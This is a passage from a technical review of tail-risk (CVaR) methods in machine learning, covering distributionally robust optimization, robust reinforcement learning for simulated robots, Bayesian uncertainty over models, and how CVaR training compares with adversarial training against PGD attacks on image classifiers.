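Their guarantee assumes that the designer supplies the family of possible shifts and that each one reweights the training distribution by a factor of at most B. Like CVaR, it therefore does not cover new outcomes. With n training examples, the worst regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by a term of order B/√n, or B/n for squared loss and a convex family of models. That lowest value may be high if no single model does well under every shift.

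The choice of family also determines which variation counts as noise. In the hospital example at α = 0.25, CVaR's uncertainty set includes one population of only 19-day patients and another of only 9-day patients. A prediction of 19 is perfect for the first and a prediction of 9 for the second, so all the variation between these patients counts as removable error rather than noise. A prediction of 14 days minimizes both the worst regret over this set and CVaR. To obtain 12, the designer has to specify that only the shares of the two groups can change.

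### A tail of squared biases

Subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't work if the noise depends on the model. Londschien points out that this happens when the inputs are noisier in some environments, because a model that relies on those inputs has a more variable error there. CVaR anchor regression avoids the baseline by splitting the error itself. In environment e, such as a hospital or a city district, a linear model with coefficients b has a mean error μₑ(b) and an error variance σₑ²(b), and its average squared error is μₑ² + σₑ². The method minimises

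Σ wₑ σₑ²(b) + γ CVaR of μₑ(b)² at level α,

where wₑ is the environment's share of the data and γ is the strength of the penalty. Only the squared mean errors enter the tail.

Londschien assumes a linear system in which each environment shifts the variables by some vector, and proves that the objective equals the worst expected squared error over a set of such vectors. At α = 1, this set is an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the average squared shift in the training data. At smaller α, an adversary can first reweight the environments by a factor of up to 1/α. Each reweighting gives its own ellipsoid, and the set is the union of these ellipsoids.

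His example of rare, large shifts shows how the sets differ. Nine in ten shifts are (±1, 0), and the other tenth are (0, ±3). The average squared shift is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in the first direction and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 in the second, so ordinary anchor regression protects against shifts within a circle of radius √(0.9γ). The circle reaches the rare shifts only if 0.9γ is at least 9, so γ must be at least 10.

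At α = 0.1 the adversary can give the rare environments any share q between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, each q gives the ellipse

v₁²/(1 − q) + v₂²/(9q) ≤ 1.

Together the ellipses fill the diamond |v₁| + |v₂|/3 ≤ 1, whose corners are the four training shifts. The diamond extends to 3 in the second direction but only to 1 in the first, and it excludes some combinations that the circle contains, such as (1, 2.5).

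A larger γ extends the guarantee to shifts that never occurred in training; γ = 4, for instance, doubles every length in the diamond. This extrapolation requires the system to be linear. The guarantee also uses the average noise level, so it doesn't bound the error in an environment that is both shifted and unusually noisy.

Londschien tested the method on New York taxi fares. He trained on about 6 million trips from July 2019, with 261 pickup zones as environments, and tested on 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones and left the overall average about the same. This held for a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network, although the theorem applies only to the linear model.

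Noise can still enter the tail through small samples. In an environment with nₑ observations, the estimated squared mean error is too high by σₑ²/nₑ on average, so a zone with few, variable trips can look biased when it isn't. Correcting for this makes the objective non-convex. If the training shifts follow an elliptical distribution, such as a normal one, lowering α has the same effect as raising γ in ordinary anchor regression, except that it makes the estimates more variable.

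### Choosing treatments from noisy outcomes

Ignoring part of the data can help if the misleading values are in the good tail. Fang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules*, study rules that choose between two treatments based on a patient's characteristics. Qi, Pang and Liu (2019), in *On Robustness of Individualized Decision Rules*, search directly for a rule with low CVaR. Fang and colleagues instead first estimate the distribution of outcomes under each treatment for patients with given characteristics, then choose the treatment with the lower CVaR.

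They compared the two methods in simulations with 200 training patients and 20 characteristics. Under covariate shift, the training patients had some extreme characteristics that the test population lacked. Under outcome shift, the training data contained extreme outcomes instead. The table gives the average loss over the worst quarter of test patients, where losses are the published rewards with the sign reversed.

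| Rule | Covariate shift | Outcome shift |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Direct CVaR, α = 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Direct CVaR, α = 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Direct CVaR, α = 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Estimated distributions, CVaR at α = 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

A smaller α made the direct method worse even in the tail, and changing the method mattered more than changing α. But each patient's best treatment was the same before and after the shift, and the same for the mean as for CVaR. These simulations therefore test how well each method learns from misleading data, which is closer to statistical robustness.

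Three further simulations without a shift, each with 1,000 patients and ten characteristics, show when the tail criterion helps. The table gives the share of patients who receive the wrong treatment when the rule compares means or CVaRs at α = 0.10, with the outcome distributions estimated by kernel smoothing or a random forest.

| Noise and treatment effect | Kernel, mean | Kernel, CVaR | Forest, mean | Forest, CVaR |
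|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, linear | 9.6% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Normal, nonlinear | 23.1% | 44.8% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| Heavy-tailed, linear | 41.6% | 10.9% | 37.2% | 11.8% |

The heavy-tailed noise was always positive, so it produced some extremely good outcomes. These distort an estimated mean, but CVaR excludes them. With normal noise, CVaR discards useful data and leads to more mistakes. If the extreme outcomes had been bad, CVaR would have concentrated on them.

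Fang and colleagues also used data from a trial of HIV drugs with 1,046 participants, where the outcome was the change in an immune cell count. Under the forest rule based on CVaR at α = 0.25, the count fell by an average of 105.4 in the worst quarter of test patients, against 108.8 under the forest rule based on the mean, but the average gain over all patients was 45.0 instead of 54.0. A third rule, based on a model of how people weigh gains and losses, gave a fall of 104.6 and a gain of 53.6. One reason the CVaR rule did not give the smallest fall may be that it minimises each patient's tail risk separately, whereas the test pooled all patients. The differences in the tail are small compared with the standard deviation of about 20 between random splits of the data.

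### Bad records and rare groups

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied misleading values in the bad tail by training neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than ERM and much less stable, both on average and on the worst of four groups defined by race and sex. They then removed the 200 training records with the highest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. Both DRO methods became accurate and stable on the remaining data. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels at random barely affected ERM but harmed both DRO methods again.

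The label flips are good evidence that DRO is sensitive to bad records. The removals are harder to interpret, because it is unlikely that a fifth of the dataset was wrong. Reoffending is hard to predict, and many of the removed records were probably correct but surprising, like the 19-day patients in the hospital.

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO, discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each training batch and applies DRO to the rest. In a batch of 1,000 patients, with ε = 0.01 and α = 0.10, it drops the 10 highest losses and averages the next 99. For CVaR, this is the trimmed average that Cont and colleagues found to be statistically robust but not coherent. Zhai and colleagues report that DORO performed better and more stably than ordinary DRO on COMPAS, photographs of faces and online comments.

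The designer has to guess ε, which should be at least the true share of bad records. DORO then computes the lowest CVaR that can remain after removing a share ε of the data. The clean data are only one possible remainder, so the true CVaR may be higher, and DORO doesn't give a worst-case bound for the clean population even if ε is large enough.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) objects that the algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even to estimate a mean. For example, suppose 60 clean records have the value 0 and 40 false ones have the value 100, with ε = 0.4 and α = 1. If training starts from an estimate of 100, the clean records have the highest losses. The algorithm discards 40 of them at every step and settles at about 67.

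In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues noted that high-loss records created by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group, and they left open whether an algorithm could protect unknown groups and also resist outliers. Zhai and colleagues present DORO as a positive answer, but this depends on the bad records having higher losses than the group that needs protection. Suppose 20 of the hospital's 1,000 patients have a rare disease and a loss of 0.9 each, while 20 mislabelled patients have a loss of 0.7 each and everyone else has a lower loss. With ε = 0.02, DORO discards every patient with the rare disease and keeps every mislabelled one.

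The size of the group limits this damage. Discarding a share ε of the data can remove at most a fraction ε/β of a group with share β, so a group of 10% loses at most a tenth of its members at ε = 0.01. A very small group could still lose most of its members. In the Waterbirds data, discarding 1% of the training images removes 47, almost as many as the 56 that show a waterbird on land. The designer could check whether the discarded images have something in common, such as their background, but DORO ranks them by loss alone.

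## Does it help to take the tail over possible models?

Many defenders of tail-risk measures accept that a model's errors can't be found from that model alone. They instead apply CVaR to a collection of models, such as fifty versions of the warehouse map that differ in where the floor is wet. They weight each map by how plausible it is, often using Bayes' rule, which starts from a prior distribution over the models and gives more weight to those under which the observed data were more probable. The resulting weights form the posterior distribution.

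CVaR can then cover uncertainty about the model alone, which Rigter calls epistemic, or it can also cover chance, which he calls aleatoric uncertainty.

### Two ways to take the tail

Let M be a model drawn at random according to the weights, and let Z be the total loss of one run under that model. The tail over models is

CVaR over M of E[Z | M],

the average expected loss under the worst share α of models. The pooled tail is

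CVaR of Z, with both the model and the run drawn at random,

the average loss over the worst share α of all runs, whichever models they come from.

The two measures can rank actions differently. Suppose two maps are equally plausible, one with a dry floor and one with a wet floor. Each delivery either arrives with no loss or ends in a crash with a loss of 200. On a steady route, the crash probability is 0.15 under both maps. On a variable route, it is 0 under the dry map and 0.20 under the wet one. The table uses α = 0.5.

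| Route | Expected loss, dry map | Expected loss, wet map | Tail over models | Pooled tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Variable | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The tail over models favours the steady route, because the variable route does worse if the floor is wet. But the pooled tail favours the variable route, because 10% of its runs end in a crash, compared with 15% on the steady route.

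The better measure depends on how often the robot will use the same warehouse. Over thousands of deliveries, good and bad luck largely cancel, and the average loss approaches the expected loss under whichever map is correct, so the tail over models describes the remaining risk. A patient who has an operation once faces both luck and uncertainty about which model is correct, and the pooled tail includes both.

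By the dual theorem, the adversary for the pooled tail can make any combination of model and run up to 1/α times as probable, whereas the adversary for the tail over models can reweight only the models. The pooled tail is therefore never lower than the tail over models at the same α.

### Training across simulated robots

An early example from robotics is the work of Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, who trained neural networks to control simulated robots with varying physical properties. One robot is a hopper, a single leg with a torso that has to hop forward without falling. Its loss is the negative of a reward for speed and for staying upright. Each round of training has four steps:

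1. Draw 240 hoppers from a distribution over torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia.
2. Run the current policy once on each hopper, for up to 1,000 time steps.
3. Keep the worst tenth of the runs.
4. Update the policy using only those 24 runs.

Training on a small tail from the start was unstable, so Rajeswaran and colleagues used all the runs in the early rounds.

The stated objective is the tail over models, but the algorithm estimates the pooled tail. It runs each hopper only once, so a run can be among the worst because the hopper is hard to control or because the run began badly. The difference probably matters little here. In the tests, the loss on a given hopper varied only with its starting position, and the tail-trained policy did almost as well in its worst tenth of runs as on average. In a noisier task, such as driving in traffic, the same algorithm could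 do much of its training on runs that went badly by chance.

Policies trained on a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 made the hopper fall if the mass was even slightly different. EPOpt trained a policy on masses around 6, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and it succeeded at almost every mass tested. EPOpt both varies the hoppers and concentrates on the worst runs, so this comparison can't show which of the two helped. A further test used varied hoppers throughout and compared training on the worst tenth of runs with training on all of them. The policy trained on the worst tenth worked across a wider range of masses and frictions.

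Training on the worst 5% of runs did not prevent every failure. The resulting policy had a mean loss of −2,889 over a grid of physical settings, with a VaR of −2,633 at α = 0.10 and −1,662 at α = 0.05. Rajeswaran and colleagues treat a loss below about −2,500 as a sign that the hopper stayed upright for the whole run, so it probably fell in 5% to 10% of the tests. The test is demanding because the grid gives extreme settings more weight than the training distribution did.

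They also tested variation that the training models left out. In training they fixed the torso mass at 6 and varied only the other three properties. The policy still worked for a broad range of masses, though a narrower range than when mass also varied in training. So a shift outside the collection of models doesn't always cause failure. But they compared this policy only with one trained on a single hopper, so the benefit may come from the variety of hoppers rather than the focus on the tail.

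EPOpt can also reweight its models using data from the robot that will use the policy. In one test, the true mass and friction were far from the values the initial distribution favoured. Five runs on that robot were enough to find a policy that kept it upright, and 11 to find a good one. Learning from scratch would have taken more than 20,000 runs. For this test, Rajeswaran and colleagues drew candidate models evenly from the whole range. They warn that drawing them from the prior, which is usually faster, is unreliable if the prior gives the true model very little probability.

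### Generating bad runs from one learned model

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) pursues the same aim with a single learned model. Its method, AD-RRL, uses a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps until a plausible run remains. AD-RRL pushes each step towards a higher predicted loss, so it can produce bad runs without generating many ordinary ones to find them. It trains the policy on the resulting runs.

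Each step draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. If g is the gradient of the predicted loss and N is the number of steps, AD-RRL moves the mean to μ + cΣg, where

c = √( 2 log(1/α) / (N gᵀΣg) ).

Foffano and colleagues claim that this keeps the likelihood ratio of every run within CVaR's cap of 1/α. But moving the mean of a normal distribution makes the likelihood ratio unbounded. With a single step, the ratio equals 1/α at the new mean and exceeds it for half the draws. Their proof restricts runs to a bounded region, but that region can extend well beyond the new mean.

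The formula does control the average logarithm of the ratio, which is log(1/α)/N per step and log(1/α) over all N steps. The distribution of finished runs therefore stays within the Kullback-Leibler ball that defines EVaR at level α. AD-RRL trains against a distribution that is in EVaR's uncertainty set but may be outside CVaR's.

Foffano and colleagues trained policies for five simulated robots, each with fixed physics, for 1.5 million steps. They compared AD-RRL with six other methods:

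- PolyGRAD is the diffusion method on which AD-RRL builds, without the push towards bad runs.
- CPPO places a constraint on CVaR.
- DR-PPO trains on randomly varied physics.
- M2TD3 trains against the worst physics in a stated range.
- PPO and TRPO are standard methods that minimise the mean loss.

The table gives the mean loss under the training physics, which is the published return with the sign reversed. More negative values are better.

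| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Reacher | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | −3,280 | −4,126 | −4,358 | 3.97 | −1,000 |
| PolyGRAD | −3,347 | −3,879 | −3,489 | 4.48 | −1,000 |
| M2TD3 | −362 | −3,117 | −2,948 | 21.28 | −635 |
| CPPO | −2,596 | −2,173 | −2,164 | 6.06 | −980 |
| DR-PPO | −2,316 | −2,429 | −2,385 | 15.80 | −1,000 |
| PPO | −2,999 | −2,408 | −1,894 | 5.17 | −1,000 |
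| TRPO | −3,270 | −2,015 | −3,091 | 6.22 | −961 |

AD-RRL did best on three of the tasks and tied for best on the pendulum, although its lead over PolyGRAD on HalfCheetah is smaller than the standard error of PolyGRAD's result. These figures do not measure robustness, because the physics did not change. A method that trains on bad runs shouldn't beat a fully trained policy that minimises the mean, so either the other methods had not finished learning or the bad runs helped AD-RRL learn faster. M2TD3 did so badly on Hopper that its results are weak evidence about the value of training against a stated range of physics.

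To test robustness, Foffano and colleagues changed properties such as mass, friction, gravity and motor strength. AD-RRL did best in most of their plots. The comparison with PolyGRAD is the most informative, because the main difference between the two methods is that AD-RRL pushes towards bad runs. On Hopper, PolyGRAD did slightly better than AD-RRL under the original physics but worse after some of the changes.

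Extreme changes also reduced AD-RRL's performance, though it generally remained ahead. Foffano and colleagues suggest that their model generates difficult runs that are plausible under the training physics, while extreme physics leads to runs that are not. This is the problem of support again, since emphasising the worst runs of one model gives little practice with runs to which the model gives almost no probability.

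### Errors that repeat within a run

A collection of models can represent an error that persists throughout a run, which a single averaged model cannot. Rigter and colleagues apply the pooled tail to a Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose state includes everything the planner has observed so far, so the planner can anticipate how its beliefs will change. For example, a taxi's navigation system starts without information about the day's traffic and gathers it on the way, but it never learns to predict the traffic lights.

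The adversary's budget covers both the prior and the transitions. At α = 0.10, the adversary could make a bad model five times as probable and a bad sequence of transitions within that model twice as probable, for a combined factor of ten.

In one of their tests, an agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. It doesn't know its chance of winning, and its prior over that chance is a beta distribution with a mean of 10/11. About two-thirds of the prior's weight is on chances above 99%, and the rest is spread over lower chances. A planner that uses only the mean treats every loss as an independent 1-in-11 event, so it estimates the chance of losing six bets in a row at about 1 in 1.8 million. Under the full prior, that chance is about 1.9%, because each loss is evidence of a bad game.

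Loss here is the starting money minus the final money. At α = 0.03, the planner that used only the mean lost everything in the worst 3% of runs, so its CVaR was 10. The method of Rigter and colleagues hardly bet at all, and its CVaR was 0.02. Because it bet so little, it gained nothing on average, while a planner that minimised the mean loss gained 49. At α = 0.20, the CVaRs of the two cautious planners differed by less than the standard error.

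In a driving test, the loss can be measured as 80 minus the return, which equals the travel time if the car arrives. At α = 0.20, the method of Rigter and colleagues had an average loss of about 52 over the worst fifth of trips, compared with about 59 for a planner that minimised the mean loss. But its average loss over all trips was higher, at about 42 compared with about 30.

Rigter and colleagues drew the true model for each of the 2,000 test runs from the same prior that the planner used. The tests therefore support the pooled tail as a way to handle chance and uncertainty about the model together, provided the prior is correct. (Their search relies on the flawed dual decomposition for static CVaR, but they measured the losses directly.)

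### Uncertainty about the goal

The losses themselves may be the uncertain part of the model. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, consider a robot that learns a task from demonstrations. Many reward functions could explain what the demonstrator did, so they draw 2,000 candidates from a posterior distribution and minimise

λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR

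of the policy's expected loss across the candidates. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between average performance and caution. This objective uses the tail over models, where each model is a different reward function and the transition probabilities are known.

Computing the best policy is easier here than for static CVaR over runs. Let u(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, and let ℓᵢ(s, a) be the loss under candidate i. The expected loss under that candidate is Σ u(s, a) ℓᵢ(s, a), which is linear in u. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR then turns the problem into a linear program.

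In the first test, a factory machine passes through four stages of wear. Leaving it alone costs little on average but could be very expensive, especially when the machine is old. Replacing parts has a more predictable cost. The policy with the lowest mean loss never replaces anything. The policy with the lowest CVaR at α = 0.01 always replaces parts at the last stage and chooses at random whether to replace them at the two middle stages.

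Random choice can help here because it diversifies. Suppose that each of two actions has an independent 5% chance of being a mistake with a loss of 100, and otherwise no loss. At α = 0.05, the tail over models is 100 for either action alone. A policy that picks each action with equal probability has an expected loss of 50 if exactly one is a mistake and 100 if both are, so its tail over models falls to 52.5. But the pooled tail for a single choice is still 100, because the chance of losing 100 is still 5%. Randomising therefore helps only someone who will make the choice many times.

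The second test uses a grid of red and white cells, and the demonstrator used only the white ones. The robot has to decide whether to take a shortcut through red cells. Minimising CVaR of the loss at α = 0.05 sends it through one red cell, because under some candidates white cells add to the loss too, so a shorter path is safer. When Brown and colleagues first subtract the demonstrator's own loss, the robot avoids red completely, because the subtraction makes cells the demonstrator never entered look riskier. The better policy depends on why the demonstrator avoided red, which the demonstration leaves unclear.

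### Separate levels for chance and model uncertainty

The pooled tail has only one level α, so the designer can't be cautious about the model without also being cautious about chance. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two kinds of caution. They give the example of a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but is unsure of the income distribution. Their measure first takes CVaR at 0.05 within each possible distribution, to select the poorest people. It then takes CVaR at 0.5 of the results across distributions, where the level sets how cautious the policymaker is about the distribution.

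Han and colleagues consider the double measure fairer than the pooled tail at 0.05, but it isn't always more cautious. Suppose there is a 95% chance that everyone earns 50 and a 5% chance that everyone earns nothing. The pooled tail then contains only people who earn nothing. The double measure can raise the weight on that possibility only from 5% to 10%, so it gives an average income of 45. The advantage of two levels is that the designer can choose each for a different reason.

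In an MDP, Han and colleagues apply both measures at every step:

V(s) = min over a { outer risk over p of [ inner risk over s′ of (loss + γV(s′)) ] },

where p is a possible set of transition probabilities, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. This makes ordinary dynamic programming possible. As with nested CVaR, however, the adversary gets a new budget at each step, so the planner treats a fixed error in the map as if it could change during the run.

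Han and colleagues also bound the difference between this value and the value under the true transition probabilities. If the inner measure is CVaR at level α and no single loss exceeds C, the difference is at most

2C / (α(1 − γ)²) × D.

D is the outer risk of the total difference between the possible and true transition probabilities, taken at the worst state and action. With losses between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and α = 0.10, the bound is 8,000 × D. No value can exceed 20 in this case, so the bound is useful only if D is below 0.0025. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but a useful guarantee requires a posterior that is already very close to the truth.

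Collecting more data concentrates the posterior around the true model of the training environment. The outer risk measure then covers less uncertainty, and the policy approaches the best one for that environment. Han and colleagues suggest stopping data collection early to keep more robustness. But the remaining uncertainty comes from having a small sample, and it may not resemble the difference between the training environment and the next one.

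### Real environments as models

A designer can also use real environments, such as a group of hospitals, as the collection of models. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) propose to calculate the average loss in each training environment and minimise a quantile of these averages. This quantile is a VaR taken over environments instead of individual outcomes. If a new hospital is a random draw from the same population of hospitals, its average loss exceeds the true VaR with probability at most α.

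As with single outcomes, CVaR depends on how high the loss is at the worst hospitals, while VaR does not. How accurately either can be estimated depends more on the number of hospitals sampled than on the number of patients. Even for a classifier chosen in advance, a new hospital has a 1-in-10 chance of having a higher loss than all nine hospitals in a sample, however many patients each one treats.

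### What the collection has to contain

Taking the tail over models answers one objection to plain CVaR, because the collection can include a map with the shelf 2 cm to the left even if the original map gives that position zero probability. If the correct map has a weight of at least α in the collection, the adversary can put all the weight on it, so the tail over models is at least as high as the true expected loss.

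If the weight is lower, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the correct map has a weight of 0.02 and gives a route an expected loss of 200, while every other map gives the route 10. At α = 0.10, the adversary can raise the weight on the correct map to at most 0.20. The tail over models is 0.20 × 200 + 0.80 × 10 = 48, less than a quarter of the true expected loss.

The collection doesn't need to contain the exact truth. Suppose that models with a combined weight of at least α each give the chosen policy an expected loss no more than η below the true one. The true expected loss is then at most the tail over models plus η. But this condition has to hold for the policy that the planner chooses, and the planner uses the same models to choose it. Rigter explains that a policy optimised in a learned model tends to exploit the parts of the model where data are missing. Models fitted to the same data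 have the same gaps. (Deliberate searches for such errors make the problem harder.)

Brown and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. Every candidate reward function is a weighted sum of the same features, such as the number of red and white cells on a path. If a fragile cable lies across one white cell and no feature records cables, none of the 2,000 candidates can penalise driving over it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee safety.

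Suppose engineers scan the warehouse ten times with a laser and make a map from each scan. A glass partition blocks the short route, but the laser passes through it every time, so none of the maps show it. The maps give the short route expected losses between 8 and 12. With equal weights, the tail over models at α = 0.10 is the worst map's expected loss, 12, so the planner prefers this route to a longer one with a certain loss of 15. The robot hits the glass and loses 200 on every delivery. More laser scans would not help, and neither would a smaller α. The pooled tail might lead the planner to choose the longer route because the maps predict ordinary crashes on the short one, but that would be luck, since the partition could just as easily have blocked the longer route.

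A sonar scan would help because sonar detects glass. It would add an eleventh map with an expected loss of 200 and a weight of 1/11, or about 0.09. The tail over models would then rise from 12 to about 183, and the planner would choose the longer route.

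## Does tail training protect against a search for errors?

A robot meets an unmapped glass partition only if its route happens to lead there. An attacker looks for such errors on purpose. An optimiser trained against an imperfect objective can have the same effect unintentionally, because training moves it towards whatever the objective scores too favourably. An attacker or optimiser can therefore make a failure happen almost every time, even if it is extremely rare under the nominal model.

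### A failure rate of one in a million

Suppose a classifier reads a medical scan correctly under all but one in a million of the small random changes, or perturbations, that sensor noise could make to it. With the 0-1 loss, the expected loss over these perturbations is 0.000001. CVaR at α = 0.01 is 100 times as large, 0.0001, which still looks negligible. But an attacker who finds a perturbation that causes an error can apply it every time, which raises the expected loss to 1.

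By the dual theorem, CVaR at α = 0.01 covers every distribution that makes no perturbation more than 100 times as probable. The attacker makes one perturbation a million times as probable. To cover the attacker, the designer needs α = 0.000001, where CVaR is 1. (A wide enough Wasserstein set would include this attacker whatever the likelihood ratio.)

The designer also has to see the failure to estimate CVaR at that level. A sample of 1,000 random perturbations of a single scan has about a 0.1% chance of containing it, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3 million perturbations. An attacker who can compute the gradient of the loss doesn't have to sample at random, since the gradient shows which small change raises the loss fastest. One common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several such steps while keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

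### Training on random perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, train image classifiers on a tail of perturbations. They average over all the training images but take CVaR over the random perturbations δ of each one:

min over θ of E[ CVaR over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where x is an image, y is its label and θ stands for the classifier's parameters. Their underlying aim is to let the classifier fail on a share α of perturbations and be right on the rest, which is a condition on VaR. They minimise CVaR because it is the tightest convex upper bound on VaR and much easier to optimise. For each image they draw 20 random perturbations, estimate the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, and update the classifier using the losses above it.

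The main alternative is adversarial training, which replaces CVaR with the largest loss over all allowed perturbations. Finding that loss exactly is usually impossible, so designers search for it with PGD or a similar attack at every training step.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A perturbation could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. The last column gives the share of images that the classifier gets right under at least 99% of random perturbations.

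| Training method | Original images | Random perturbations | PGD attack | Right under 99% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| ERM on randomly perturbed images | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| CVaR over perturbations | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 88.55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 82.32% |

CVaR training almost removed the effect of random noise, and on test images it reached a lower CVaR at α = 0.05 than any other method in the paper. But under attack, the trained model was right less than 1% of the time, no better than ERM. The invented scan example also combines a low tail risk with near-certain failure under a search.

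The result on handwritten digits was less extreme. CVaR training raised accuracy under attack from 0.01% to 26.03%, while adversarial training with PGD reached 94.45%.

Robey and colleagues also report that lowering α improved accuracy under attack and reduced accuracy on the original images. But with 20 perturbations per image, lowering α below 0.05 does not change the estimate, because CVaR is then the largest of the 20 losses. The researchers were surprised to find that larger values of α tended to give better results even on random perturbations, and they suspect that training is unstable at small values.

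### What worst-case training costs

Robey and colleagues know that their method doesn't stop a determined attacker. They argue that adversarial training is too conservative, since a few rare perturbations account for most of the loss in ordinary accuracy it causes. On CIFAR-10 that loss is ten percentage points.

The loss of ordinary accuracy varies a great deal between datasets and methods, though. On handwritten digits, PGD training lowered it only from 99.37% to 99.16%. On photographs of house numbers, an adversarial method called DALE had 93.85% ordinary accuracy, compared with 94.44% for ERM, and 51.98% accuracy under attack. CVaR training had 95.00% ordinary accuracy on the same photographs but only 3.11% under attack.

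Their theoretical argument concerns two classes of normally distributed data in d dimensions, where a perturbation can move an input by up to ε in any direction. To withstand every perturbation, a linear classifier needs a margin of ε between the input and the decision boundary. To withstand all but a share α of random perturbations, it needs a margin of only about

ε × z / √d,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. The margin is small because, in many dimensions, a random perturbation is almost perpendicular to the direction of the boundary. The extra error from demanding this kind of robustness therefore shrinks towards zero as d grows, for any fixed α above zero. At α = 0 it doesn't shrink.

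The same formula shows that the smaller margin gives little protection. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and for α = 0.000001 z is about 4.75, so the margin is about 0.086ε. An attacker can cross it by moving the input a tenth of the permitted distance in the right direction. For the margin to reach half of ε, α would have to be below 10⁻¹⁹⁰, which is too small for any sample to reveal. Robustness to random noise is easy to achieve in many dimensions because it requires a much smaller margin than robustness to an attacker. The theorem limits the overall length of the perturbation, whereas the experiments limit the change in each colour value.

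They also prove that adversarial training can need more data than ERM. For any level α₀ below one half, they construct a learning problem in which worst-case learning needs more examples than ERM by a factor of order log₂(1/α₀), while learning at level α₀ needs about as many as ERM. At α₀ = 0.000001, that logarithm is about 20. The proof does not show that image classification is such a problem.

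Robey and colleagues make a strong case for CVaR training when the perturbations come from a noisy sensor, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats it. Adversarial training gives up accuracy, but it provides protection against an attacker that CVaR training doesn't.

Later work confirms the weakness under attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that earlier training on random perturbations gave almost no worst-case robustness, and that methods using CVaR or EVaR also struggled to remain competitive on that measure. It proposes searching for failures with Langevin dynamics, which follow the gradient of the loss while adding random noise at each step. This produces a spread of high-loss perturbations instead of a single worst one, and the method reweights them to estimate the probability of failure. This search can find rare failures that 20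 random draws would miss.

A designer concerned only with random noise still has to choose which noise distribution to expect. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robustness to random perturbations, tests models under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, including models trained on each type and models trained with PGD. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) instead learns a harmful noise distribution from data and reports the lowest probability of a correct answer over an admissible set of distributions, which is a form of DRO. If that set included distributions that put all their probability on any single perturbation, the measure would become worst-case robustness.

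Changing the noise from uniform to Laplace is still a much milder test than a new type of attack. Rotating a photograph, for example, can change many colour values by far more than 8/255, the limit used in both CVaR and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Robey and colleagues leave the extension to more general shifts for future work.

### Robots that receive altered observations

An attacker can also mislead a robot by changing what it observes at each step. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem with CPPO, which minimises the mean loss while keeping the CVaR of the total loss below a threshold that changes during training as the policy improves.

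Their argument starts from a bound. Let V be the difference in expected future loss between the worst state and the best state. Let R be the largest size of the loss at a single step, and γ the discount factor. If an attacker replaces each true observation with an altered one, the expected loss changes by at most

(γV + 2R) × D / (1 − γ).

Here D measures how much the alteration changes the policy's choice of action. It is the largest change, over all states, in the probability that the policy gives to any set of actions. Ying and colleagues derive a similar bound for errors in the transition probabilities, also proportional to V, and conclude that reducing V should help against both.

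V can't easily be calculated, so the paper constrains CVaR instead. The two are only loosely linked, because V depends on the worst state anywhere, while the paper's theorem relates the CVaR of the total loss only to the expected losses from the starting states. The constraint also doesn't directly limit D, and an attacker will look for alterations that make D large. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and D = 0.05, the term containing R allows a change of 10 even if V is zero.

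Ying and colleagues trained ten policies with each method on each of five simulated robots. They then added Gaussian noise to the observations in one test and moved each observation one step along the gradient in another. CPPO did clearly better than the other methods on Swimmer and Hopper under noise, and on Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah under the gradient attack.

This is some evidence that a tail constraint can help against a simple search, but CPPO was already ahead before the disturbance. Its mean loss was −3,145 on Hopper, against −2,726 for ordinary PPO, and −182.5 on Swimmer, against −122.0 (these are the published rewards with the sign reversed). That advantage may explain part of its lead under attack. It may also be unreliable, since PPO did better than CPPO on Hopper and HalfCheetah in the later comparison by Foffano and colleagues. A single gradient step is also a weak attack,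 and Ying and colleagues don't report a test with PGD, which takes many steps.

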